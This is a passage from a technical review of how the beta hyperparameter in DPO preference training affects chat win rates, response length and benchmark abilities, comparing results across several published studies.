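| Qu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 26.8 | 16.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 17.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 21.0 |

For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the best win rate is only about 4 to 6 points above the rate with no preference training. A sweep on that model can tell a good beta from a very bad one, but differences among the better values will often be smaller than the sampling error. If the win rate stays flat across such a sweep, that is little evidence about larger models. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct the gap is 21 points, so the effect of a poor beta could be clear.

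The gains also depend on the benchmark. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, DPO raised the win rate of the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on Arena-Hard from 9.4% to 33.1%, a gain nearly four times as large as on AlpacaEval 2. The instruct version gained only 7 points on Arena-Hard, a third of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of beta can therefore look important on one chat benchmark and nearly irrelevant on another, even for the same trained models.

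### Did the fixed learning rate favour low betas?

Qu and colleagues varied only beta and kept the learning rate at 5e-7, which they took from the SimPO protocol. Another rate might therefore have suited the higher betas better.

The sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues partly addresses that objection. It allowed a beta of 0.1 to be paired with any learning rate up to 1e-6, and 0.1 still didn't win in any of the chat settings. So the advantage of a low beta holds when the learning rate is doubled. Neither study tried the much higher rate of 1e-5 that Meta used with a beta of 0.1 for Llama 3, and both trained for a single epoch, while Zephyr and Tulu 2 trained for three. The higher learning rate or extra epochs may be why 0.1 worked in those recipes. Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted chat quality against the ratio of learning rate to beta, which suggests that the two settings need to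 be chosen together.

The same comparison hints that 0.01, the lowest beta Qu and colleagues tested, was not the best value in their setup either. The tuned run on a very similar model and the same two datasets, with a beta of 0.003 and a learning rate of 1e-6, reached 26.8% instead of 19.2%. The two SFT checkpoints already differed by 3.5 points, which explains part of the gap.

In their main experiments, Qu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.01, DPO's best value in the sweep. DPO would have looked much worse at the library default. Their choice is some evidence against bias, even though a method that adjusts beta looks more useful if fixed values perform badly.

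### Beta compared with the choice of method

Win rates differ more between a good and a bad beta than between many of the methods proposed to replace DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods in the same way. Four of them, including DPO, compare the chosen response directly with the rejected one. At 8 billion parameters, these four reached length-controlled win rates from 26.8% for DPO to 28.3%, a spread of 1.5 points. The other four, which score the two responses separately, reached 20.8% to 23.2%.

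In the main comparison by Qu and colleagues, DPO with a beta of 0.01 had a win rate of 19.2%, close to SimPO's 19.7% and ahead of the 16.9% for KTO, a method that learns from responses marked good or bad. With a beta of 0.1, DPO would have scored 8.7%, which is less than half of SimPO's win rate and behind KTO and three other methods that DPO had beaten. A paper that reports a large improvement over DPO should therefore say which beta it used for DPO and whether it tried others.

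Tuning can make as much difference to the other methods. IPO, the squared-error variant, scored 28.2% on Llama 3.1 8B after the search by Gorbatovski and colleagues, but 8.6% on Llama 3 8B in the comparison by Qu and colleagues. The starting checkpoints differ too little to explain a gap of about twenty points, so the settings are the more likely cause.

The best beta also changed when Pan and colleagues replaced the reference model. Their method first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses it as the reference for a new run that starts from the SFT checkpoint. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the best beta rose from 0.005 to 0.2 with the same preference pairs. The new reference model already favors many of the chosen responses, so the margin on those pairs starts out negative instead of zero. A beta tuned for ordinary DPO therefore doesn't carry over to variants that measure the margin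 from another model, even when the loss formula is the same.

### Would another judge prefer the same betas?

All the chat figures so far depend on a model's judgments. When Qu and colleagues considered using Arena-Hard for their paper, OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 that judged the earlier results, so they used GPT-4.1 to rescore the models released with the SimPO paper. These included a DPO model and seven trained by other preference methods. The SFT checkpoint scored 26.4%, the DPO model trained from it scored 16.3%, and all the other preference-trained models also scored below the checkpoint. On a newer set of hard prompts from the same benchmark, the SFT checkpoint scored 9.2% and the DPO model 2.3%.

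The order had been the opposite on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. If GPT-4.1 prefers the SFT checkpoint to a DPO model, it may also prefer higher betas, which keep the model closer to that checkpoint. Qu and colleagues' ranking of betas could then partly reverse, but this test didn't vary beta, so that is only a possibility.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Gorbatovski and colleagues scored their tuned Llama models on MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5, a judge from outside the GPT family, and DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 4.14 to 5.31. The two judges that Mahadik and colleagues compared also largely agreed on all but the smallest model, though only for betas from 0.01 to 0.04. Disagreement between judges may depend more on the prompts than on which judge is newer, since Arena-Hard is mostly technical. For a developer whose users ask technical questions, an AlpacaEval sweep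 alone is weak evidence for a beta of 0.005.

### Narrower tasks

The best betas were generally higher on tasks with a more limited range of good answers. For forum summaries, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested 0.1, 0.05 and four lower values, and 0.05 gave the best result. A higher beta may have suited summaries because they are much shorter than chat answers. The margin is a sum over tokens, so it has less room to grow on shorter texts. Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.5 for summaries, which is ten times the best value in this sweep and outside the range it tested.

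The tuned DPO model won 91.2% of its comparisons, against 35.6% for the SFT checkpoint. Seven of the eight tuned methods finished between 90.2% and 92.6%, and with 500 posts the standard error on each figure is about 1.3 points. The task was easy enough that these methods were indistinguishable once tuned.

Beta can still affect chat win rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta to ORPO and ASFT, which normally have none, so that a beta of 1 reproduces the original loss. Tuning it raised ORPO's win rate on summaries by 7 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On chat with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gains were 3.5 and 8.3 points. So a poor beta could lower ASFT's win rate far more on summaries, the easier task, than on chat. These losses use length-normalized log-probabilities and odds in place of the reference model, so their beta values don't transfer to DPO.

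Mathematics is the only case where 0.1 was the best beta. The same group trained Qwen2.5 on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and tried DPO betas from 0.001 to 0.2. The best was 0.1 at 7 billion parameters and 0.05 at 14 billion. DPO raised the average score over six sets of mathematics problems from 22.2% to 30.2% on the smaller model and from 24.0% to 32.8% on the larger. These problems have checkable answers, so the choice of beta didn't depend on a judge's taste. A preference for a correct solution over a wrong one is also more consistent than a preference between two chat answers. The result is consistent with Kruzhilov's claim that noisier labels call for a smaller beta, which implies that cleaner labels should tolerate a larger one.

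The default beta can change a model a great deal, as a medical application shows. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B Instruct to rewrite intensive-care nursing notes in a clear professional format. They built 21,210 pairs from 7,070 notes by ranking three versions of each note, with a GPT rewrite checked by experts first, Mistral's own rewrite second and the original note last. They trained for one epoch with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7, the same two values with which Qu and colleagues gained only 1.9 points in their chat experiment.

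On the nursing notes, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the expert-checked version, rose from 0.173 to 0.318, and clinical reviewers' average accuracy score rose from 65.2 to 79.6 out of 100. The nursing pairs always favour one style of note, whereas UltraFeedback mixes creative writing, code and factual questions. A model can probably learn such a consistent preference while staying close to its reference model, so a low beta would add less. The nursing model also trained for longer, with about 1,300 updates at 16 pairs per batch, nearly three times as many updates as the chat model.

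## How does beta change the length of responses?

Lowering beta tends to raise a model's chat win rate and make its answers longer. Because model judges favor long answers, some of the increase in win rate could come from length alone. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, as the first to examine this problem in DPO. They also cite earlier comparisons of 13-billion-parameter models, in which win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer.

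### Why DPO lengthens answers

In preference datasets, chosen responses are often slightly longer on average than rejected ones. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which contains conversations ranked by people, the chosen response averages 79.6 tokens and the rejected one 75.7. In TL;DR, a set of forum posts with short summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are only 5% and 8%, much smaller than the variation in length within each dataset.

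The DPO margin makes this small difference easy for the model to use. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that length affects the margin directly because log-probabilities are summed over tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) formally proves that DPO training is sensitive to length.

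At every token before the last, the model could have ended its response but didn't. Suppose training halves the chance of stopping after each token from 2% to 1%. The model's average response then doubles from 50 tokens to 100, and the log-probability of each continuation rises by about 0.01. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, this adds about 0.5 to the margin. Both responses lose the same amount of log-probability on their final stopping token, so these losses cancel in the margin. When the rejected response is longer, the same change reduces the margin, so the overall effect depends on the balance between the two kinds of pairs in the dataset.

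Beta affects how far the model shifts toward longer responses, through the factor e^(reward/beta) at the optimum. Suppose annotators give answers 0.001 of extra reward per token. They would then prefer an answer with 50 more tokens only 51.2% of the time, if the two were otherwise equally good. The table shows the average length at the optimum if the reference model has a 2% chance of stopping after each token.

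| Beta | Average length at the optimum (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.05 | About 4,900 |

Real models don't have a constant chance of stopping, and real training runs end well before the optimum, so actual answers grow much less. But the example shows that a preference for longer answers too weak to notice in the data could double their length at the default beta and barely change it at a beta of 0.5.

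### What Park and colleagues measured

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, then trained it with DPO at betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They trained for one epoch on HH and on about 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, in batches of 128 at a learning rate of 5e-7. For each model, they sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer.

On both datasets, average response length increased as beta decreased. DPO's answers were about twice as long as the responses in the preference data, and many had lengths that were rare in that data. The paper calls length "inversely proportional" to beta. Taken literally, this would make answers at a beta of 0.05 ten times as long as those at 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the twofold increase over the preference data. The paper plots the lengths but doesn't list an average for each beta, so the direction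 of the effect is clearer than its size.

Most of the growth in length happened early. On HH with a beta of 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT checkpoint's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, based on GPT-4's comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers, also peaked then. Over the rest of the two epochs, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues think that DPO quickly learned to write longer answers, which the judge rewarded, and then failed to learn subtler preferences. A developer who judges this run by its early win rate could therefore mistake longer answers for better ones.

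To explain the growth, they examined the reward implied by the trained model, which is beta times the log ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference models give a response. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the model's own answers. They concluded that the length bias appears when the model writes answers unlike its training data.

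However, part of that correlation comes from the measurement. When a model samples its own text, each token is on average more likely under that model than under the reference model. The sum of log ratios therefore tends to rise with length even if the model hasn't learned to favor long answers, so the measured lengths are stronger evidence than this correlation.

A beta of 0.1 doesn't always double the length of answers. Park and colleagues also used that beta to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The average length on MT-Bench rose from 252 for the SFT checkpoint to 276 after DPO, an increase of about 9.5%. The starting model, data and prompts all differed from those in the HH experiment, so we can't tell which of them caused the smaller increase.

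### What the length penalty did

Park and colleagues then subtracted a penalty, alpha, from the reward for each token. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × margin + alpha × (chosen length − rejected length))

The extra term reduces the weight of training pairs where the chosen response is longer. With an alpha of 0.01 and a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term equals 0.5, and the pair's gradient weight at the start of training is 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

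The length penalty kept answers much closer in length to the SFT checkpoint's. At the same beta, the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so one might have expected the shorter answers to lose more often.

With the penalty, models trained at lower betas wrote answers about as long as those of the unpenalized model at a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. (The paper gives these lower betas as 0.05 and 0.01, but 0.01 is probably a typo for 0.1, since the paper lists no runs at 0.01.) So a lower beta improved the answers in ways that length doesn't explain.

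The low-beta models had also moved further from the reference model, even though their answers were no longer than those of the model with a beta of 0.5. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence across their runs, so length is a poor substitute for KL divergence in measuring how far a model has moved.

Length is also hard to predict at very low betas. Kruzhilov found that, at a fixed learning rate, KL divergence falls again below some beta, which suggests that answers might get shorter again there too. If so, the lowest beta in a sweep wouldn't always give the longest answers.

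Qu and colleagues later compared the length penalty with other methods on newer models. On Llama 3 8B, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 19.5%, which is well within the error. On Qwen3 8B, the length-controlled rate rose from 17.2% to 19.3%, while the raw rate barely changed, from 13.1% to 13.2%. Shorter answers that the judge liked equally well would produce this pattern. However, each rate has a standard error of 1.0–1.2 points, so the 2.1-point gain could be noise.

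### Reading length from two win rates

Qu and colleagues report win rates but not response lengths for the five fixed betas they tested, though the gap between the length-controlled and raw win rates gives indirect evidence about length. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled rate is usually higher than the raw rate when a model's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and lower when they are longer. If a lower beta lengthens answers that start out short, the length-controlled rate should no longer be higher than the raw rate.

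The table shows this lead for each model, in percentage points in the second column and in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in the third. The length correction's regression uses log odds.

| Model | Lead in points | Lead in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 3.1 | 0.64 |
| Beta 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| Beta 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Beta 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.44 |
| Beta 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| Beta 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.10 |

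As beta decreases, the lead in points stays roughly the same until beta reaches 0.01, but the lead in log odds shrinks steadily from a beta of 0.3 downwards. Points are misleading here because a raw win rate of about 4% has little room to fall, however short the answers are. The Qwen3 8B results show the same problem. Compared with the SFT checkpoint, DPO increased the lead from 3.7 to 4.1 points but reduced it from 0.61 to 0.32 in log odds.

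The pattern fits answers that start shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's and lengthen as beta falls, but other things can also change the gap:

- The regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model, so the gap can shrink because the judge's verdicts depend less on length.
- Long answers often contain more lists and headings, and the regression may attribute the judge's liking for these to length.
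- The effect of length levels off for large differences, so a few very long answers count differently from a small increase in all of them.
- Small differences between gaps may be noise, although the errors of the two win rates partly cancel because they use the same verdicts.

The gap can therefore suggest that length changed, but it doesn't measure the change in tokens. Developers who have saved the answers can count the tokens.

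### Does the gain from a low beta survive length control?

In this sweep, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the raw win rate by 11.9 points and the length-controlled win rate by 10.5. Controlling for length therefore removed about an eighth of the gain, or about a quarter when the gain is measured in log odds. Length seems to explain some of the advantage of a low beta, but not most of it. The equal-length comparison by Park and colleagues supports the same conclusion, using a different model, judge and method of controlling length.

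Both results depend on a judge, though, and a judge can still prefer one of two equally long answers because it sounds more confident or is better formatted. The correction may also remove too little of the effect of length when a model's answers differ from the baseline's in ways that the regression can't represent.

### Is some of the added length useful?

Length control can also overcorrect. If training with a low beta leads a model to include an important warning or a step it would otherwise have missed, its answers get both longer and better, but the length-controlled win rate may undercount the improvement.

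In one example from Park and colleagues, the models were asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT checkpoint replied only "No." The DPO model trained at a beta of 0.1 wrote a long paragraph that suggested renting a truck from a gas station and buying its manual, then went on to discuss the environmental benefits of renting. The penalized model gave a much shorter answer, explaining that the driver needs a license, although its claim that drivers also need 2.5 years of experience is doubtful. The best answer was longer than one word, but most of DPO's extra text didn't help. Park and colleagues chose their examples to show the penalized model winning, so this one isn't evidence of how common such padding is.

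The win rates are better evidence of whether the extra text was useful. If it was, removing it should have lowered the win rate, especially with a judge biased toward longer responses, but the change was too small to detect. That result comes from a small model, 256 prompts and two tasks that favor brief answers. A stronger model might have more useful material to add, particularly when a user asks for a detailed explanation.

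Later work also suggests that better answers needn't be longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports better performance than existing methods, especially on reasoning, with outputs 10–40% shorter. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a method that divides each response's log ratio by its length. It won 65.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.05, and its answers were 3.6% shorter on average.

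A reward model judged that comparison, and the win rate had no length correction, so shorter answers had no built-in advantage. But the method also used how strongly annotators preferred each response and a learned scale for each prompt. Without the learned scale, the win rate fell to 56.6%, so length normalization does not account for the whole improvement.

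## Does the beta that wins chat comparisons also preserve benchmark abilities?

Chat judges reward answers that they like to read, so a high win rate doesn't show whether a model can still solve a math problem or follow a formatting instruction. Mahadik and colleagues scored each of their DPO runs on both chat comparisons and static benchmarks. On their main dataset, the same beta was best for both in five of eight models, while the best learning rate differed between the two in all eight. They tested no beta above 0.08, so their results don't show whether the usual 0.1 protects abilities that 0.01 would damage. The evidence on that comes from smaller experiments, and some of the clearest is from PPO instead of DPO.

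### How the study compared chat and static scores

Mahadik and colleagues started with the base versions of Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the same supervised fine-tuning, then ran one epoch of DPO at each combination of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04).

The researchers then added combinations wherever a model seemed to do better outside that range. The 4-billion-parameter model got the most, 18 in total, including a beta of 0.08 at four learning rates. The others got between 10 and 17, for a total of 70 runs on the main dataset. The researchers tried several of the added learning rates only with a beta of 0.01. Three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, were trained with only the nine shared combinations. Each combination used one training seed.

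Four chat measures made up one group: the Elo rating, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The other group had seven static benchmarks.

| Static benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Largest standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 3.6 |
| IFEval | Instructions about the form of an answer | 541 | 2.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 817 | 1.7 |
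| ARC-Challenge | Science questions that need some reasoning | 1,172 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible continuations of a passage | 10,042 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the standard error for a model that gets half the questions right, which is where the error is largest. Because all runs answer the same questions, the difference between two runs is usually a little less noisy than these figures suggest. Even so, a one-point change means very little on GPQA, though it is probably real on HellaSwag.

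Of the seven benchmarks, only GSM8K and IFEval have the model write an answer. Only IFEval uses the model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. The other six test the model outside the format it uses in chats, so a change in how it answers real questions might not show up in their scores.

To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers took each run's score, subtracted the average over all runs of that model and divided by the standard deviation. They averaged these standardized scores over the four chat measures to get a chat score, and over the seven static benchmarks to get a static score.

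This method hides the size of the differences. If GSM8K scores varied by ten points and PIQA scores by half a point, the two benchmarks would still count equally. It also compares DPO runs only with each other, so the best static run in a grid could still be worse than the SFT checkpoint. The researchers published every run's score on every benchmark, so readers can look up the GSM8K or IFEval result at a particular beta.

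### How large the differences were

At 4 billion parameters, 16 combinations of four learning rates and four betas were tested, and the best and worst differed by 295 Elo points. With that gap, the better model wins about 85% of comparisons.

DPO's 176-point gain over the SFT checkpoint probably refers to the best setting. If so, the worst setting was about 119 points below the checkpoint and would lose to it in about two of every three chat comparisons.

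These gaps can't be attributed to beta alone, because the learning rate also varied. Among the same 16 models, a different combination scored best on HellaSwag.

### Chat measures agree with one another, and static ones don't

For each model size, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the runs by each benchmark and measured how well each pair of rankings agreed. There are six pairs of chat measures and 21 pairs of static benchmarks. The table gives the average correlation, with the standard deviation across pairs in brackets.

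| Qwen3 size | Chat measures | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.47 (0.20) | 0.03 (0.54) |
| 1.7 billion | 0.84 (0.10) | 0.27 (0.55) |
| 4 billion | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.18 (0.37) |
| 8 billion | 0.57 (0.17) | 0.01 (0.64) |
| 14 billion | 0.63 (0.18) | −0.10 (0.58) |

The standard deviations suggest that the static scores are not just noise, even though their average correlation is near zero. If two benchmarks ranked 10 to 18 runs at random, their correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 to 0.33, but the observed figures are 0.37 to 0.64. Some pairs of static benchmarks therefore agree strongly while others rank the runs in nearly opposite orders, and a setting that is good for one ability is often bad for another.

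The researchers expected some of this disagreement because they picked the seven benchmarks to cover different skills. The disagreement still makes the static average a risky guide for a developer, since the run with the best average may be one of the worst at mathematics. The researchers also redrew the set of benchmarks at random many times and recalculated the winners. The chat winner among the nine shared combinations stayed the same in 52% to 94% of the redraws, depending on model size, and was more stable than the static winner at every size.

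Chat measures can rank the same runs differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo gave similar rankings of the nine runs, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.95. AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with the other three, from −0.17 to −0.42.

That matters for the low betas that won earlier chat sweeps, because those sweeps relied heavily on AlpacaEval 2, and one used this same base model. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that AlpacaEval's method is part of the reason, since its judge picks a winner by outputting a single token, without writing an explanation. They didn't test this explanation separately.

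The gap between chat and static agreement also shrinks with some datasets. When the researchers repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback, the average correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 0.53 among static benchmarks, close to the 0.57 among chat measures. At 14 billion parameters, the average correlation among static benchmarks was again about zero.

### Which settings won

For each model on the main dataset, the next table shows the combination with the best chat score and the one with the best static score.

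| Model | Best chat score: learning rate, beta | Best static score: learning rate, beta | Same beta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8e-6, 0.01 (only beta tried) | 4e-6, 0.04 | No |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 (only beta tried) | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 4e-7, 0.01 (only beta tried) | 2e-6, 0.01 | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | Yes |
| Qwen3 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | No |
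| Llama 3.2 1B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1e-6, 0.02 | 4e-6, 0.02 | Yes |

Eleven of the 16 winners have a beta of 0.01. Three of these had no competition from other betas at their learning rate, so they show that the learning rate suited the model but provide little evidence about beta. In the other eight, 0.01 beat higher values in a direct comparison.

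In the three models where the best beta for chat comparisons differed from the best beta for static benchmarks, the benchmark beta was higher twice and lower once. If a higher beta protected benchmark abilities within this range, the benchmark beta should have been higher more consistently. Rankings from single-seed runs can also change easily, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 at 14 billion parameters may not reappear in a repeat.

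The learning rates differ much more. Static benchmarks favoured a higher rate than chat did in six of the eight models, by a factor of five at 4 billion parameters and ten at 8 and 14 billion. This is surprising because a higher learning rate normally moves a model further from its SFT checkpoint, so one might expect it to weaken the model's abilities.

Perhaps the larger models learned something from the preference pairs that raised their scores on the static benchmarks. The combined scores aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't show how each run compared with the SFT checkpoint.

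All these results come from a narrow range of betas. The lowest beta tested, 0.01, won most often, and the highest was 0.04 for seven of the eight models. The best beta also depended on the data. With UltraFeedback, it was 0.04 over all benchmarks combined, the highest tested, at every size except the smallest.

Mahadik and colleagues searched a wider range of betas, up to 1, in a preliminary experiment. For each Qwen3 model, an algorithm chose 20 combinations of settings, looking for the lowest loss on held-out pairs. At both 4 and 14 billion parameters, the run with the lowest loss had a beta of about 0.016 and the best static score of the completed runs. A low beta can therefore be good for static benchmarks even when the search allows much higher ones. However, the algorithm concentrates its trials where the loss is already low, so it may have tried few high betas.

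The learning rate again affected chat and static benchmark scores differently. At 4 billion parameters, the run with the best static score came 16th out of 19 on chat. Its learning rate was 2.6e-5, about 65 times the best rate for chat in the main grid.

### Which abilities fall first?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows individual abilities more clearly, although it kept beta fixed for its DPO runs. It applied DPO to the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT checkpoint with 14 preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. It also ran DPO with the same hyperparameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives the scores in percent, grouped by ability as in the study.

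| Ability | Benchmarks | Tulu 2 13B before DPO | Range after DPO, 14 datasets | Change on Llama 3 8B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | MMLU | 55.4 | 54.7 to 55.7 | +1.4 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard | 47.8 | 46.0 to 50.9 | −2.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 45.1 | 37.7 to 46.6 | −0.8 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 54.7 to 69.3 | +12.2 |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | 91.8 | 58.1 to 93.1 | −1.1 |
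| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 1 and 2 | 44.2 | 43.4 to 52.8 | +7.8 |

Scores on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, hardly changed after training on any of the 14 datasets. Coding scores fell below the SFT checkpoint's on 7 of them, by as much as 7.4 points. Safety scores fell the most, by about 24 and 34 points after training on two datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

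TruthfulQA scores mostly improved, by nearly 13 points on the best version of UltraFeedback. These scores aren't comparable with those in the Qwen3 study, where the models only rated listed options. Here the model wrote its own answers, and two trained classifiers judged whether they were truthful and informative.

DPO on UltraFeedback raised the 13-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by 3.1 points, but DPO lowered the Llama 3 model's score by 2.4 points. The Llama 3 model started more than ten points higher, so it may have had more reasoning ability to lose.

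The data alone doesn't explain these losses. On the same 60,908 pairs from the Nectar dataset, DPO cut the coding score to 39.0, while PPO kept it at 45.6, slightly above the checkpoint's score. Averaged over five datasets, PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

The beta behind these DPO figures is unclear. In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues tried betas of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with learning rates of 5e-6, 5e-7 and 5e-8. They report that the settings from Zephyr and Tulu 2 worked best and give the beta as 0.01, but both of those recipes used 0.1, so one of the two statements must be wrong. They don't list the pilot scores, so readers can't tell how GSM8K or any other benchmark changed between those betas.

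The order in which abilities decline is easier to see in their PPO runs. They continued training with their best PPO setup for three epochs and measured every benchmark along the way. AlpacaEval 2 kept improving. IFEval peaked after about half an epoch and GSM8K after one, and both then declined. MMLU stayed about the same.

A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval would therefore have trained for three epochs or longer, well after the model began to get worse at following precise instructions and doing arithmetic. The same may happen with DPO, because both methods push the model towards answers that a judge prefers. But PPO generates new responses as it trains and learns from a reward model's scores, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the timing could be quite different.

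### Does a higher beta protect them?

In PPO, it does not. Beta in PPO is the weight on the KL penalty, and the beta in the DPO loss comes from it. Ivison and colleagues gradually lowered this weight while training models with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the lowest beta they plotted, but GSM8K scores fell significantly. With the smaller reward model, the average over all 11 benchmarks also dropped sharply as beta decreased.

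The best beta was lower with the larger reward model than with the smaller one. In their final recipe, the researchers used 0.0325 with the larger model and 0.05 with the smaller. They reason that a better reward model is harder to overoptimize against, so the trained model can move further from its starting point before quality declines. DPO has no separate reward model, but by the same reasoning it should tolerate a lower beta when its preference pairs are more accurate.

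They also offer a reason why AlpacaEval scores kept rising. GPT-4 produced the preferences for the reward models and also judges AlpacaEval, so a model that follows the reward model more closely scores higher. The DPO sweeps that favoured betas between 0.003 and 0.01 have the same overlap, since versions of GPT-4 both rated the UltraFeedback answers and judged AlpacaEval 2. Part of the advantage of a low beta in those sweeps may come from fitting GPT-4's preferences, and the same training could be making the model worse at mathematics without anyone noticing.

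Direct evidence from DPO is more limited. The appendix of *Antislop* (2025), a study of how to remove repetitive patterns from a model's writing, compares DPO at betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The comparison used Gemma 3 12B and a training set designed to suppress 1,000 banned items. The quality of the model's output fell by less than 1% at a beta of 1, but markedly at the lower betas.

However, at a beta of 1, DPO suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items, while the paper's own method suppressed 94.4% and kept the loss of quality below 1%. The high beta preserved the model's writing largely because it changed the model less, which is also why high betas lost most of the gain in chat win rates.

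These preference pairs, which the paper calls a "final-token" set, are an extreme case. If the chosen and rejected responses differ only in their last token, the whole change in preference has to come from that token. To match a 90% preference at a beta of 1, the trained model must make the ratio of the chosen token's probability to the rejected token's about nine times what it is in the reference model. At a beta of 0.01, the factor is e^220, a number with 96 digits.

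Training stops long before the model reaches that point, but the loss keeps pushing toward it, so damage to the rest of the model's writing is unsurprising. In ordinary chat pairs, hundreds of tokens share the margin, so a beta of 0.01 is much less dangerous than it was in *Antislop*, which is poor evidence against using that value for chat.

Results from programming show little effect of beta. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested DPO with three betas and PPO with four on APPS, a set of programming problems. DPO scored between 12.0% and 12.56%, and PPO between 13.0% and 15.1%. The paper concludes that a beta of 0.1 works consistently well and that too large a beta may harm both methods, but the DPO scores on this benchmark differ by only about half a point, which is too little to support a preference for any of the three values.

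Programming was also the skill being trained, so the experiment shows how well DPO taught it, not whether a model keeps its coding ability after training on chat preferences. The same applies to mathematics, where Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on worked solutions. They got their best mathematics scores with betas of 0.05 and 0.1, roughly ten times the betas that won their chat sweeps.

A beta that works well for training on mathematics pairs may not preserve mathematical ability when a model trains on chat pairs. Those sweeps used different starting models as well as different data, so the tenfold difference may not be due to the subject alone. To test how beta affects benchmark abilities during chat training, a developer could train two models on the same chat pairs, one at 0.01 and one at 0.1, and compare both with the SFT checkpoint on GSM8K and IFEval, the two benchmarks on which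 scores fell in the long PPO run while AlpacaEval scores were still rising.

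## Can beta be set too low?

Beta can be set too low, although in several chat sweeps win rates kept rising as researchers lowered it to 0.01 or even 0.003. As a model moves away from its reference model, it usually improves at first because it learns what the annotators prefer. If the KL divergence keeps growing, quality peaks and then falls, which is called overoptimization. On this account, beta is too low when it takes the model past the peak before training ends.

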